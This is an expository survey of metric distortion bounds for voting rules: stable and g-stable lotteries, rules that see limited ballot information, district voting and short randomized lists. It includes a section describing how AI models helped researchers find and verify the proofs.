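Both groups of voters contribute to the loss, and changing k reduces one group's contribution while increasing the other's. The voters at o do the most damage, since each loses two units and adds nothing to o's cost. A larger k allows fewer of them, because at most a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the electorate can rank o above everyone in the lottery. But it also makes the rule almost insensitive to voters who rank o above only part of the lottery. A voter who ranks o above half of the lottery prefers o to all k draws with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is 1/4 for k = 2 but less than 1/1000 for k = 10. A good rule should respond both to voters who rank o above the whole lottery and to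 those who rank it above only part.

### A random number of draws

Shah makes the number of draws random. Let K be a random positive whole number whose distribution we fix before seeing any ballots. A random-size stable lottery ensures that, for every candidate c, a random voter prefers c to all K draws with probability at most the expected value of 1/(K + 1). The proof that such a lottery exists is the same as for a fixed k.

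The random-size stable lottery makes all K draws from one lottery, chosen before K is known, so it differs from a mixture of stable k-lotteries for different values of k. In the same 60/40 split, when K is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the maximal lottery elects b with probability 1 and the stable 2-lottery elects b with probability 0.8, so mixing them evenly elects b with probability 0.9. The random-size stable lottery elects b with probability 1. Candidate a then beats the draws only among the 40 percent of voters who prefer it, which is within the limit of (1/2 + 1/3)/2, or about 41.7 percent.

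The first version of Shah's paper proved a bound of 2.3282, barely below 7/3. The second version lowered the bound to 2.1441 by drawing K from 1, 2, 9 and 10 with probabilities of about 0.463, 0.195, 0.157 and 0.186. The small values of K respond to candidates with broad but moderate support, and the large values respond to candidates whom many voters rank at the top.

The lottery doesn't do better in every election. For the 60/40 split, it elects b with probability 0.84 and has a distortion of 2.12, compared with 1.97 for the stable 3-lottery. It does better in the elections that are hardest for a fixed k.

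#### A potential that telescopes

Shah's proof also corrects each voter's loss by an amount that averages to zero, but does so separately for each distance from o. As before, fix a radius x and call a candidate far if it is more than x from o, and near otherwise. On voter v's line, let qᵥ(x) be the length of the stretch from the left end to the first near candidate. In the biased metric, the candidates in this stretch are those for which v's extra distance exceeds x, so adding up qᵥ(x) over all radii gives Lᵥ.

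If we increase the radius from x to x + Rᵥ, every candidate who is still far lies in the stretch we have just measured, to the left of qᵥ(x). Otherwise, the voter would rank some candidate above another who is closer to o by more than Rᵥ, which contradicts the definition of Rᵥ.

For each radius, stationarity limits how high the far candidates can be in the voters' rankings on average. Shah turns this limit into a correction for each voter and finds an increasing function W with W(0) = 0 such that the corrected value of qᵥ(x) is at most

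$$W(A)-W\big(q_v(x)\big)$$

for any point A to the right of all the far candidates. (Radii at which the lottery can elect only far candidates need a separate inequality.) At the first radius, we can take A = 1. At each later one, we can take A to be the previous value of qᵥ:

$$\big[W(1)-W(q_v(x))\big]+\big[W(q_v(x))-W(q_v(x+R_v))\big]+\dots\ =\ W(1)$$

The intermediate terms cancel. Every radius belongs to exactly one such sequence, and each sequence starts between 0 and Rᵥ, so the total for voter v is at most W(1)·Rᵥ. The distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2W(1).

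To find a good distribution for K, Shah's program tried all 6,195 sets of at most four whole numbers from 1 to 20, optimized the probabilities for each set, and then refined the most promising ones. The search tests the inequalities at only finitely many points, so it doesn't prove that they hold everywhere. For the chosen distribution, a separate program verifies them at every point using exact fractions, giving W(1) ≈ 0.57201.

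#### The limit of this family

Shah also proves that every distribution for K leads to a distortion above 2.136. The proof uses three elections. In each election, the distortion exceeds 2.136 if a certain weighted average over the possible values of K is negative. Shah multiplies the three quantities being averaged by positive constants and shows that their sum is negative for every whole number K. At least one of the three averages is therefore negative for any distribution, so the distortion in that election is above 2.136.

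A better distribution could therefore improve on 2.1441 by less than 0.009, assuming the distribution stays the same for all ballots.

### From powers to any increasing function

The rank r of a candidate on a voter's ballot is the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to a single draw from the lottery. The candidate beats k independent draws with probability rᵏ. With a random number of draws, this becomes a weighted average of powers. For Shah's second version, it is

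$$g(r)\approx 0.463\,r+0.195\,r^2+0.157\,r^9+0.186\,r^{10}$$

The number of draws matters only through this function, so Cai and colleagues drop the draws and allow any continuous function g that never decreases. The attacker names a candidate and wins with probability g(r), where r is the candidate's rank on a random voter's ballot. A g-stable lottery keeps the attacker's best chance as low as possible. (If the candidate is itself in the lottery, r is a random point in its interval on the voter's line.)

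The function g determines how much weight the rule gives to support in different parts of the rankings. If g rises steeply near 1, the rule gives most weight to voters who rank a candidate above nearly everyone else in the lottery. Setting g(r) = r gives a maximal lottery, which also gives weight to moderate support.

The guarantee generalizes too. Against a g-stable lottery, no attacker wins with probability above the average height of g,

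$$\tau=\int_0^1 g(r)\,dr$$

which equals 1/(k + 1) for g(r) = rᵏ. The minimax argument no longer works for every g, since it needs g to be convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Cai and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead. It shows that there is a lottery in which every candidate with a chance of winning is also a strongest possible attacker against that lottery. If we draw the attacker from the lottery itself, its rank on any ballot is uniformly random, so it wins with probability τ on average. All these candidates are equally strong, so each wins with probability exactly τ, and no other candidate does better.

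Stationarity takes a similar form. If we pick a random voter and a point r on her line, with density proportional to g(r), and elect the candidate at that point, every candidate wins with the same probability as in the original lottery. For g(r) = rᵏ, picking r this way is the same as taking the rightmost of k + 1 random points on the line.

### Elections that shape g

Cai and colleagues work out what g should look like from difficult elections. They fix a lottery and a metric, then choose ballots that make the lottery g-stable but give it a high expected cost.

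It helps to rescale g into a score that is 1 at the top rank and 0 on average:

$$\text{score}(r)=\frac{g(r)-\tau}{g(1)-\tau}$$

A lottery is g-stable exactly when every candidate it can elect has an average score of 0 over the voters and no other candidate has a positive average.

#### An excellent candidate with no chance

The election behind the 7/3 bound has a version for every g. The lottery never elects o, and all the other candidates are interchangeable and equally far from o. Some voters rank o first and are located at o. The rest place o at a rank r with a negative score, and there are just enough of them to make o's average score 0. If w is the fraction who rank o first, then w/(1 − w) = −score(r), and the same calculation as before gives a cost ratio of

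$$1+2\left(r+\frac{w}{1-w}\right)=1+2\big(r-\text{score}(r)\big)$$

The score at such a rank must therefore be at least r − λ to guarantee a cost ratio of 1 + 2λ. For g(r) = r², the score is (3r² − 1)/2. The worst rank is r = 1/3, where the score is −1/3 and the cost ratio is again 7/3.

If these were the only difficult elections, a rule could get arbitrarily close to 2. The ideal score would be r − 1/2 at every rank below the top and then jump to 1. We can approximate it by letting K be 1 with probability 2/3 and a very large number with probability 1/3.

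#### A near-tie between two groups

When two candidates are almost tied, that function leads to a distortion close to 3. Apart from the jump, its score is a straight line, so the lottery elects the narrow leader with probability close to 1, as a maximal lottery would.

More generally, suppose the lottery elects candidates far from o with total probability p, and candidates at the same point as o with probability 1 − p. Some voters rank the whole near group first and are located at o. The others rank the near group last and are halfway between the groups. Let T be the total score of the top stretch of a voter's line with length 1 − p, and −B the total score of the bottom stretch of the same length. The near group earns T from each voter at o and loses B with each of the others. For the scores to balance, the numbers of voters of the two kinds must be in the ratio B to T, which makes the cost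 ratio

$$1+2p\cdot\frac{B}{T}$$

A group must therefore gain much more from being at the top than it loses from being at the bottom. With the straight line, B and T are equal, and the ratio approaches 3 as p approaches 1. With g(r) = r², B is only about half of T when p is close to 1, so the ratio is about 2. Cai and colleagues get further conditions from voters who rank part of the far group above the near candidates and part below.

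A third family of elections combines these ideas. The lottery never elects o, and its candidates are at two different distances from o. Some voters rank the group farthest from o at the top, some at the bottom, and some in the middle, just below o. Balancing the scores of o and the farthest group sets a minimum for the score at high ranks, and this minimum depends on the scores at lower ranks.

The function Cai and colleagues chose follows these limits closely. At the lowest ranks it stays as low as the near-tie elections allow. At middle ranks it follows the line r − λ from the elections in which o cannot win, and at high ranks the minimum from the third family. Just before r = 1 it rises steeply, because voters who rank o first cause a large loss without adding to o's cost.

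### The best member of the family

Cai and colleagues prove a limit for the whole family by writing the conditions from the first two families of elections for g at evenly spaced ranks. This gives a system of linear inequalities that has no solution for λ = 0.56162, so no fixed g can guarantee a distortion of 2.1232 or less.

The proof of the 2.1248 upper bound slices each voter's loss by distance, as Shah's does, and adds a correction based on o. By stability, o's average score is at most 0, so the proof can lower the slices of voters who rank o high and compensate by raising those of voters who rank o low. There is room for this increase because few candidates in the lottery rank below o on the latter voters' ballots, which keeps their slices short.

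The remaining inequalities involve only g and a few auxiliary functions, not voters or candidates. Any g that satisfies them has distortion at most 1 + 2λ in every election. A program verifies them for a piecewise polynomial function. For groups of candidates whose total probability is close to 0 or 1, some of the inequalities become too tight for the program to check directly, so Cai and colleagues reduce those cases by hand to simpler conditions.

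Cai and colleagues used a longer proof, verified in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step, to show that the family's optimum is between 2.12465 and 2.12466. The shorter proof gives a bound about 0.0001 weaker, but people can follow its argument.

| Family of rules | No rule in the family can guarantee less than | Best guarantee proved |
|---|---|---|
| Stable k-lotteries with fixed k | 2.3333 | 2.3333 |
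| Random-size stable lotteries | 2.136 | 2.1441 |
| g-stable lotteries | 2.12465 | 2.12466 |
| All randomized rules | 2.1126 | 2.12466 |

### The part that AI models played

AI models found most of the proofs in this section. Cai and colleagues had the idea of studying the distortion of stable k-lotteries. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then proved the bound 1 + 2λₖ, which surprised them. They credit it with the ideas of treating each voter separately and combining stationarity with a potential function. When they asked it to extend the argument to g-stable lotteries, it first proved a bound of about 2.236 and then, after more prompting, one of about 2.137 with a much more complicated proof.

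The researchers spent several weeks simplifying that proof with the model, and their first version, in September 2026, had a bound of 2.13713. They then asked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, for the exact optimum of the family. It found matching upper and lower bounds of about 2.12466 and wrote the Lean proof. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote up the exact result without a human author. The researchers got the shorter proof of 2.1248 by working with both of these models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to remove as much complexity as they could. They wrote the final paper themselves, with AI help on copyediting and figures.

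Shah's account is similar. GPT-5.6 Sol derived all the proofs, while Shah supplied research directions, connections to earlier work, and strategies for the proofs and the computer search. Shah then verified the details and simplified the arguments, often with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Readers can check the proof for stable k-lotteries line by line. The bounds of 2.1441 and 2.1248 combine a written proof with a program that verifies a fixed list of inequalities, so readers don't have to trust the search that produced the function. The family's optimum is established to within 0.00001, and Lean checks the whole argument.

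### The remaining gap

The best guarantee is now about 0.012 above the lower bound of 2.1126. A better choice of g cannot close this gap, because no fixed g gives a guarantee below 2.12465. Closing it will take either a different kind of rule or a stronger lower bound.

One possibility is to choose g after seeing the ballots, which the limit for the family doesn't rule out. The rule that solves Pulyassary and Swamy's linear program for each set of ballots is already optimal, but nobody has proved a better guarantee for it than the one for g-stable lotteries.

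## How much of the rankings must a rule see?

The g-stable lottery that guarantees a factor of 2.1248 needs every voter's full ranking. Many elections collect less. A ballot may have space for only one name, or the organizer may know only who won each pairwise vote. The table gives the smallest factor that a rule can guarantee for elections of every size with each type of information.

| What the rule sees | With a lottery | Without a lottery |
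|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 2.1126 to 2.1248 | 3 |
| Percentage of voters with each ordering of any four candidates | 2.2 | 3 to 3.8284 |
| Percentage of voters with each ordering of any three candidates | 2.3333 | 3 to 3.8284 |
| Percentage of voters on each side of every pairwise vote | 3 | 3.1828 to 3.8284 |
| Winner of every pairwise vote | 4 | 5 |
| First choices | 3 | no finite guarantee |

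Each of the first five rows contains all the information in the rows below it, except the last row. First choices are the exception because they and the pairwise percentages don't determine each other.

The lower bounds for lotteries, from the second row down, all use the same argument. The opponent chooses ballots for which the information available to the rule is symmetric across the m candidates, then picks the best candidate at random. Any lottery elects that candidate with probability 1/m on average, so for at least one choice of the best candidate, the probability is at most 1/m.

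### First choices

Suppose there are m voters and each names a different candidate. The opponent picks a candidate o to be the best and puts o's supporter at o, two units from every other candidate. Every other voter is one unit from o and from her own first choice, and three units from the rest. The total distance to o is m − 1. The total distance to any other candidate is 2 + 1 + 3(m − 2) = 3(m − 1), exactly three times as much. The average ratio over all choices of o is therefore

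$$\frac1m\cdot 1+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\cdot 3\ =\ 3-\frac2m$$

for any lottery. Gross, Anshelevich and Xia (2017), in *Vote Until Two of You Agree*, proved this bound, and Kempe's rule, described earlier, achieves it.

A deterministic rule does far worse on the same ballots. If it elects w, the opponent can put all the other candidates and their supporters at one point, one unit from w, and put w's single supporter halfway between that point and w. The total distance is then m − 1/2 to w and 1/2 to any other candidate, so the ratio is 2m − 1. With 100 candidates, that is 199, compared with 2.98 for the best lottery.

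A lottery doesn't need everyone's first choice. Under the 2-Agree rule of Gross and colleagues, randomly drawn voters give their first choices until two name the same candidate, who wins. With m candidates, this takes at most m + 1 answers. Like Kempe's rule, it makes candidates with little support less likely to win, since they are rarely the first to get a second vote. Its guarantee is 2.335 with three candidates and 2.551 with four, close to the limits of 2.333 and 2.5. With seven or more candidates, its proven bound is above 3, and random dictatorship, which uses only one voter's first choice, has a better bound.

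Deterministic rules can also work from a sample, but they need more from each voter. In *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) proved that the full rankings of a random sample of order m/ε² voters are enough for a factor of 3 + ε with 99 percent probability, however large the electorate.

### Ballots with several names

Kempe proved a lower bound of (2m − t)/t for deterministic rules when each voter lists only her t favourites, in order. The proof uses ballots on which every possible list appears equally often, so a fraction t/m of the voters lists the winner w. Those voters are halfway between w and the other candidates, who are all at one point. The remaining voters are at that point and rank w last, which their lists don't show. The ratio of w's total distance from the voters to any other candidate's is therefore 1 + 2(m − t)/t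 = (2m − t)/t.

Gross and colleagues extend their argument to lotteries by replacing each candidate with a cluster of t candidates. Every voter lists one whole cluster, and the clusters have equal support. There are ⌊m/t⌋ clusters (m/t rounded down), so no lottery can guarantee less than 3 − 2/⌊m/t⌋ when t is below m/2. The table shows the results for 100 candidates.

| Names on each ballot | No deterministic rule can guarantee less than | Guarantee of a known deterministic rule | No lottery can guarantee less than |
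|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 19 | 61 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 7 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 13 | 2.11 |

A lottery guarantees a distortion of 2.98 in every row because it needs only voters' first choices. Longer ballots help a deterministic rule much more than a lottery. Having voters rank ten candidates instead of one lowers the deterministic limit from 199 to 19, but the lottery limit only from 2.98 to 2.8.

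The deterministic guarantees for 10 or more names come from the formula 6m/t + 1, proved by Anagnostides and colleagues. Their rule elects a candidate who is linked to every rival by a chain of at most two pairwise votes, each with enough support. Kempe's argument needed chains of up to three, and his original bound was 79m/t. Anagnostides and colleagues conjectured that a matching like the one behind Plurality Matching exists for a fraction t/m of the voters. If it does, the bound would fall to 4m/t − 1, which is 3 when voters rank everyone.

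The problem remains even if voters can report something other than their favourites. Kempe also considered ballots on which each voter sends b bits of any information about her ranking, with all voters using the same code. With m candidates, any deterministic rule then has distortion at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. A full ranking of 100 candidates takes about 525 bits, and if each voter sends only 10, the bound is 18.6.

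### Only the winner of each pairwise vote

Some rules, such as Copeland's, use only the winner of each pairwise vote and ignore the margin. Frank and Lederer measure how useful this information is by counting the wins in a chain from one candidate to another. If a chain of ℓ wins leads from b to a, then b's total distance is at most 1 + 2ℓ times a's, which gives the earlier factors of 3 for one win and 5 for two.

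They use a lottery that resembles the Uncovered Set Min-Cover lottery for the median distance. The factors for one and two wins are also 3 and 5 there, so by the same argument the expected factor is at most 4.

For the lower bound, arrange an odd number m of candidates in a circle and let each beat the next (m − 1)/2. The opponent picks a best candidate o and uses two equal groups of voters:

- The first group is at o, two units from all other candidates.
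- The second group is one unit from o and from the candidates who beat o, and three units from the candidates whom o beats.

The average distance is 1/2 to o, 3/2 to a candidate who beats o, and 5/2 to a candidate whom o beats. All pairwise votes that need to go against o, or against a candidate who beats o, can be exact ties in these two groups, so a tiny number of additional voters can tip them in the required direction. The ballots depend on o, but the rule sees the same circle every time. Averaged over all choices of o, any elected candidate has a ratio of

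$$\frac1m\Big(1+\frac{m-1}{2}\cdot 3+\frac{m-1}{2}\cdot 5\Big)=4-\frac3m$$

A deterministic rule elects a single candidate, so it cannot average over several as a lottery does. Whichever candidate it elects, the opponent can choose distances so that the best candidate is one who beat the winner head-to-head, which gives a distortion of 5.

#### How many pairwise votes to hold

Anagnostides and colleagues study a knockout tournament, which uses only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairwise votes among m candidates. A chain of wins, with at most one from each round, links the winner to every other candidate, so with 16 candidates and four rounds the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. The distortion grows with the logarithm of m.

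With fewer than m − 1 votes, no rule, deterministic or randomized, has a finite guarantee. The candidates then fall into at least two sets, with no vote comparing candidates from different sets. If the lottery can elect someone from one set, the opponent can put all voters almost exactly at the candidates in another set and move the first set arbitrarily far away.

### Pairwise percentages without a lottery

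When the rule also uses the margins, a maximal lottery guarantees a distortion of 3, and no lottery that uses only pairwise percentages can do better. The best possible distortion for deterministic rules with the same information is still unknown. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) placed it between 3.1128 and 3.9312, and Lin and Wang narrowed the range to 3.1828–3.8284.

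Write s(x, y) for the fraction of voters who prefer x to y. Suppose w is the winner and o the best candidate. By the half-distance inequality, w has a ratio of at most 1 + 2λ whenever s(o, w) ≤ λ·s(w, o). With λ = √2, this means that w needs about 41.4 percent of the votes against o. Lin and Wang's rule lets w make up for a heavier defeat with other pairwise votes. Draw an arrow from x to y whenever

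$$s(y,w)\ \le\ \lambda\, s(x,o)$$

An arrow from w to o is the direct condition. A path of several arrows from w to o gives the same guarantee.

In the earlier three-voter cycle with ballots abc, bca and cab, the direct vote guarantees only a factor of 5 if a wins and c is best. But an arrow runs from a to b, since s(b, a) = 1/3 is less than √2 × s(a, c) = 0.47, and another runs from b to c, since s(c, a) = 2/3 is less than √2 × s(b, c) = 0.94. The path from a to c through b improves the guarantee to 1 + 2√2, about 3.83.

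The guarantee doesn't get worse as the path gets longer. Charikar and his coauthors showed in 2025 that it is enough to check one inequality for each way of dividing the candidates into two groups with w in one and o in the other. Any path from w to o has an arrow that crosses from w's group to o's, and that arrow provides the inequality.

If no path leads to o, the rule may use a path to a substitute k instead, provided that s(o, w) ≤ λ·s(k, o). Lin and Wang prove that with λ = √2, at least one candidate always passes the test against every rival. If none did, the failures would form a cycle whose inequalities contradict one another. With five or six candidates, the same rule with a smaller λ guarantees 3.3346.

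The lower bound uses a table of pairwise percentages for 17 candidates. For each candidate, a computer found ballots that produce this table and a metric in which that candidate's total distance is at least 3.1828 times the minimum. A deterministic rule that sees only this table must elect the same candidate in all 17 cases, so in one of them its winner is at least that far from the minimum.

### Groups of three and four

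Some systems ask people to compare only a few options at a time. Cai and colleagues cite the ways machine-learning systems collect human preferences as one reason to study rules that see only such comparisons. Charikar and his coauthors introduced these rules in 2025. They found deterministic rules whose distortion approaches 3 as the groups of options being compared grow, and a lottery based on triples whose distortion is below 3 by a tiny, unspecified amount. The stable 2-lottery guarantees a distortion of at most 7/3 and also needs only triples, because its game depends only on how often each candidate is the favourite of three.

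Cai and colleagues prove that no lottery can do better with triples. They hide the best candidate o among many interchangeable candidates, so that o looks like all the others in every small group. If w is now the fraction of voters who rank o first, the average cost of o is 1 − w in the simple metric from the earlier lower bounds. Half of the voters prefer o to any given rival, so the rival's ratio is

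$$1+\frac{2\cdot\frac12}{1-w}\ =\ 1+\frac{1}{1-w}$$

The opponent wants as many voters as possible to rank o first without giving o away.

When half of the voters rank o first and the other half rank o last, with the rivals in random order, every pairwise vote is a tie, and a rule that sees only pairs has a ratio of 3. Rankings of triples would reveal this pattern, because o is never in the middle of a triple.

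Suppose a quarter of the voters rank o first and the others rank o above about a third of its rivals. In a random triple that contains o, o comes first with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3)² = 1/3 and last with probability 3/4 × (2/3)² = 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for the middle. The rule therefore cannot distinguish o from any other candidate using triples either, and the ratio is 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

If o blends into every triple, at most a quarter of the voters can rank o first. Let Y be the fraction of rivals that a random voter ranks below o. To blend in, Y must have the same average and the same average square as a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, namely 1/2 and 1/3. Then (3Y − 1)²/4 has an average of 1/4. Since it is never negative and equals 1 when Y = 1, Y can equal 1 for at most a quarter of the voters.

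For groups of four, the average cube must match too.

| Groups the rule sees | Voters who rank o first | Where the other voters rank o | Limit for lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/2 | last | 3 |
| Three | 1/4 | above a third of the rivals | 7/3 |
| Four | 1/6 | 2/3 of all voters in the middle, 1/6 last | 11/5 |

A g-stable lottery also reaches the limit for groups of four. The power rʲ is the chance of beating j draws, so if g is a polynomial whose highest power is r³, the rule needs to see only groups of four. Cai and colleagues give g(r) = r − (3/2)r² + (3/2)r³, for which the distortion is exactly 11/5.

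Extending the calculation to groups of five gives a lower bound of 2.125, because at most a ninth of the voters can rank o first. This is just above the 2.1248 guaranteed with full rankings. For groups of six, the same construction gives about 2.09, which is weaker than the general lower bound of 2.1126. So nearly all of the improvement from 3 to 2.1248 could in principle come from comparing five candidates at a time, though the lower bound doesn't show whether a rule can achieve it.

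### Voting in districts

A rule may also lose information because votes pass through districts. *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) studies n voters divided into k districts. Each district elects a local winner from its own voters' rankings. A second rule then picks one of the local winners, knowing only the district sizes and how each local winner would rank the others by distance.

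There are several ways to add up the costs. The table shows the best possible guarantees, or the range in which they lie. The second rule's figures without a lottery are for a slightly more generous model, in which it may elect any candidate.

| Cost to minimize | No lottery | Lottery only among local winners | Lotteries at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the district averages | 7 to 11 | 5 − 2/k | 3 − 2/n for equal districts |
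| Average of each district's largest distance | 4.24 to 7 | 3 | 3 − 2/n to 3 |
| Largest district average | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest distance of any voter | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For the ordinary average in the first row, a lottery helps at each stage. Abam and colleagues obtain 5 − 2/k by using Plurality Matching in each district and then drawing a district at random. Let o be the best candidate, and let D be the average distance to o among voters in the drawn district. Their average distance to their local winner is at most 3D, so the winner is at most 4D from o. Every voter elsewhere is therefore at most 4D farther from the winner than from o. On average over the draw, the winner's average distance from voters is at most 1 + 4 = 5 times the minimum. The district that supplied the winner has a factor of 3 instead of 5, which accounts for the 2/k.

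No lottery at the second stage can improve on this, because the local rules may already have discarded o. Suppose each district has two voters. One ranks o first and a local favourite second, and the other reverses them. A deterministic local rule must break this tie. With enough candidates, some candidate loses at least half of such ties. Let o be that candidate, and choose k rivals who beat o, one for each district. Put o's supporters at o, two units from the rivals, and each other voter halfway between o and her favourite. The total distance to o is k. The total distance to any local winner is 2k + 1 + 3(k − 1) = 5k − 2, so every possible outcome has a ratio of 5 − 2/k.

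Lotteries in the districts prevent this, since o then has a chance of surviving every tie. Abam and colleagues draw a voter at random in each district, elect her favourite there, and then draw a district. If all districts have the same number of voters, this is random dictatorship over the whole electorate, with the same guarantee of 3 − 2/n. Dividing the electorate into equal districts therefore doesn't worsen the guarantee of random dictatorship, but it raises the best possible guarantee without a lottery from 3 to at least 7.

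In the other rows, lotteries matter at only one stage or at neither. For the largest district average, local lotteries lower the factor from 5 to 3, and a lottery among the local winners brings no improvement. For the average of each district's largest distance, a lottery among the local winners achieves 3 by itself, and local lotteries add almost nothing. For the largest distance of any voter, lotteries don't help. Abam and colleagues found that even without districts and with full rankings, no lottery can guarantee a better factor for the largest distance than the 3 that deterministic rules already achieve.

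## How little randomness is enough?

A lottery can give every candidate some chance of winning, in proportions few voters could check. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a much simpler draw can beat the deterministic limit of 3. Their rule deterministically builds a list of K names from the ballots, then picks one entry uniformly at random. A name may appear more than once, but K must not depend on the number of voters or candidates.

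The organizer can publish such a list before a public draw. Cai and colleagues compare it to the two consuls whom voters in ancient Rome elected each year, who alternated monthly in charge. In many models, sharing an office this way is equivalent to drawing one holder at random.

A short list also keeps out fringe candidates. If the list has K entries, each listed candidate wins with probability at least 1/K. So if the draw has distortion D, no listed candidate's total distance can exceed 1 + K(D − 1) times the minimum. With two entries and a distortion below 3, this limit is less than 5 times the minimum. Under random dictatorship, a candidate with one first-choice vote can win even when their total distance is 2n − 1 times the minimum.

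The drawback is coarser probabilities. With two candidates and a 60/40 split, the best lottery has distortion 1.92, and a three-entry list that names the leader twice has distortion 2. The best two-entry list names the leader twice, which is majority rule, and has distortion 2.33. The worst split for two entries is about 58.6 to 41.4, where naming the leader twice and naming each candidate once both give distortion 1 + √2. So no rule with a uniform two-entry list can guarantee less than about 2.41.

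### Copying a lottery onto a list

We could make a list of K candidates by drawing them independently from a good lottery. In any one metric, the list's expected social cost is the same as the lottery's. But the opponent chooses the metric after seeing the list, so the list's cost must be close to the lottery's in every metric at once.

In general games, the number of draws needed for a good copy can grow with the number of options. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, proved that for maximal lotteries it does not. On the line that represented a voter's ranking in the proof for stable lotteries, with her least favourite candidate on the left, the K draws become K uniformly random points. The share of points to the left of any position should be close to the length of that stretch. A standard inequality from statistics shows that the largest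 excess is at most

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8K}}$$

on average, however many candidates divide the line. This holds for every voter, so it also holds for the average over the electorate, and at least one list does no worse than this average. With 160 draws from a maximal lottery, Δ is just under 0.05. Some list of 160 entries therefore ensures that a random voter prefers any given candidate to a random entry with probability at most 55 percent.

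Terrible candidates with a tiny chance of winning are a harder problem. In *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, Jia and Peng (2026) give an example with two candidates, a and c, where 1 percent of voters prefer c and the rest prefer a. The veto lottery, which is half of the mixture that guarantees 2.5, elects c about once in 10,000 draws. Even if c's total distance is 199 times a's, this raises the expected total distance only slightly. But if c appears on a list of 50, it wins at least one time in 50, and the expected total distance could be 4.96 times the minimum.

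Cai and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries don't have this problem, because every candidate they can elect has distortion at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12. Suppose a maximal lottery can elect j, and o is the best candidate. A random voter prefers j to a candidate drawn from the lottery with probability exactly 1/2, and prefers the drawn candidate to o with probability at least 1/2. For any θ between 0 and 1/2, the candidates whom at least a fraction θ of the voters rank below j have more than 1 − 2θ of the lottery's probability. Those whom at least a fraction 1/2 − θ rank above o have more than 2θ. These shares add up to more than 1, so some candidate belongs to both groups. Applying the triangle inequality through that candidate limits j's total distance from the voters relative to o's, and θ ≈ 0.22 gives the best bound.

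A long enough list drawn from a maximal lottery therefore has distortion barely above 3. To get below 3, Cai and colleagues add entries from another rule that does well when the maximal lottery is close to its worst case. This rule first removes candidates until no remaining candidate beats another by a clear margin, then samples from a stable lottery over the rest. On its own, it guarantees only that distortion is at most about 15, so they give it very little weight.

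The resulting K is constant but enormous. *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) works out the constants and shows that the proof gives a list of more than a billion entries, with a distortion about 7 × 10⁻⁹ below 3. Cai and colleagues conjecture that two entries are enough.

### Approaching 2.5 with longer lists

Jia and Peng proved a general result about copying lotteries. If a lottery has distortion at most D, and every candidate it can elect has distortion at most H, then for every K some list of K entries has distortion at most

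$$D+(H+1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8K}}$$

The proof again adds up, over all radii x, the probability that the winner is more than x farther from a random voter than the best candidate o. On each voter's line, such winners fill a stretch at the left end, so replacing the lottery with the list adds at most Δ at any radius. By the triangle inequality, a listed candidate's distance from o is at most the sum of the two candidates' average costs, which is at most H + 1 times the cost of o. Nothing is added beyond that radius, so the total increase is at most (H + 1)Δ times the cost of o.

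The 2.5 mixture needs trimming first, because its veto lottery can elect candidates with arbitrarily high distortion. In the veto process, voters wear down all the candidates' scores between time 0 and time 1. Jia and Peng remove every candidate whose score reaches zero before some time τ:

- A removed point of score that lasted until time s contributes 2s to its candidate's probability. Removing these candidates therefore takes away at most τ² of the veto lottery's probability.
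- If candidate j lasts until time τ, the far candidates' total score limits how many voters can rank all candidates near o above j, as in the proof of 2.5. It follows that j's distortion is at most 1 + 2/τ.

A larger τ raises the lottery's distortion but makes the lottery easier to copy. The best choice of τ gives a distortion of at most 2.5 + ε with a list whose length is of order 1/ε³.

| Distortion | Entries that suffice |
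|---|---|
| Below 3 | 164 |
| 2.7 | 2,099 |
| 2.6 | 14,828 |
| 2.51 | about 11.9 million |

Without the trimming, a length of order 1/ε² would be enough. It is enough for the older rule with distortion 2.753, because every candidate that rule can elect already has bounded distortion. The method would also extend to the lottery that guarantees distortion 2.1248 if every candidate it can elect has bounded distortion.

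Drawing a winner from the list is simple, but finding the list is difficult because Jia and Peng's method searches through all possible lists. Ten candidates can form about 300 trillion lists of 164 entries. We can also treat the list as a committee elected by a deterministic rule, where one candidate may hold several seats. With 164 seats, the committee's total distance from the voters, summed over all seats, is less than three times what it would be if the best candidate held every seat.

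### Two candidates with unequal probabilities

Seddighin and Seddighin proved that in every election, some lottery over two candidates has distortion at least a fixed amount below 3. The two probabilities may differ, unlike in the conjecture of Cai and colleagues. A computer can find the best such lottery in polynomial time.

They also give a simple formula for elections with a popular candidate. Suppose a fraction r of the voters ranks b first. The other candidate, a, is the winner of a modified Plurality Veto in which only the remaining voters hand out points, but everyone removes them. Let o be the best candidate. Split o's average cost into C_in, the part from b's supporters, and C_out, the part from everyone else. Then

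$$\text{cost}(b)\le \text{cost}(o)+\frac{2(1-r)}{r}\,C_{\text{in}},\qquad \text{cost}(a)\le \text{cost}(o)+\frac{2}{1-r}\,C_{\text{out}}$$

The bound for b follows from the half-distance inequality, because if b is far from o, so are b's supporters. The bound for a comes from matching voters to partners, as in Plurality Veto. All the partners are outside b's group, so only C_out appears in this bound.

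For r = 1/2, b costs at most 2C_in more than o, and a costs at most 4C_out more. Electing b with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3 gives an expected extra cost of at most

$$\frac23\cdot 2C_{\text{in}}+\frac13\cdot 4C_{\text{out}}=\frac43\,\text{cost}(o)$$

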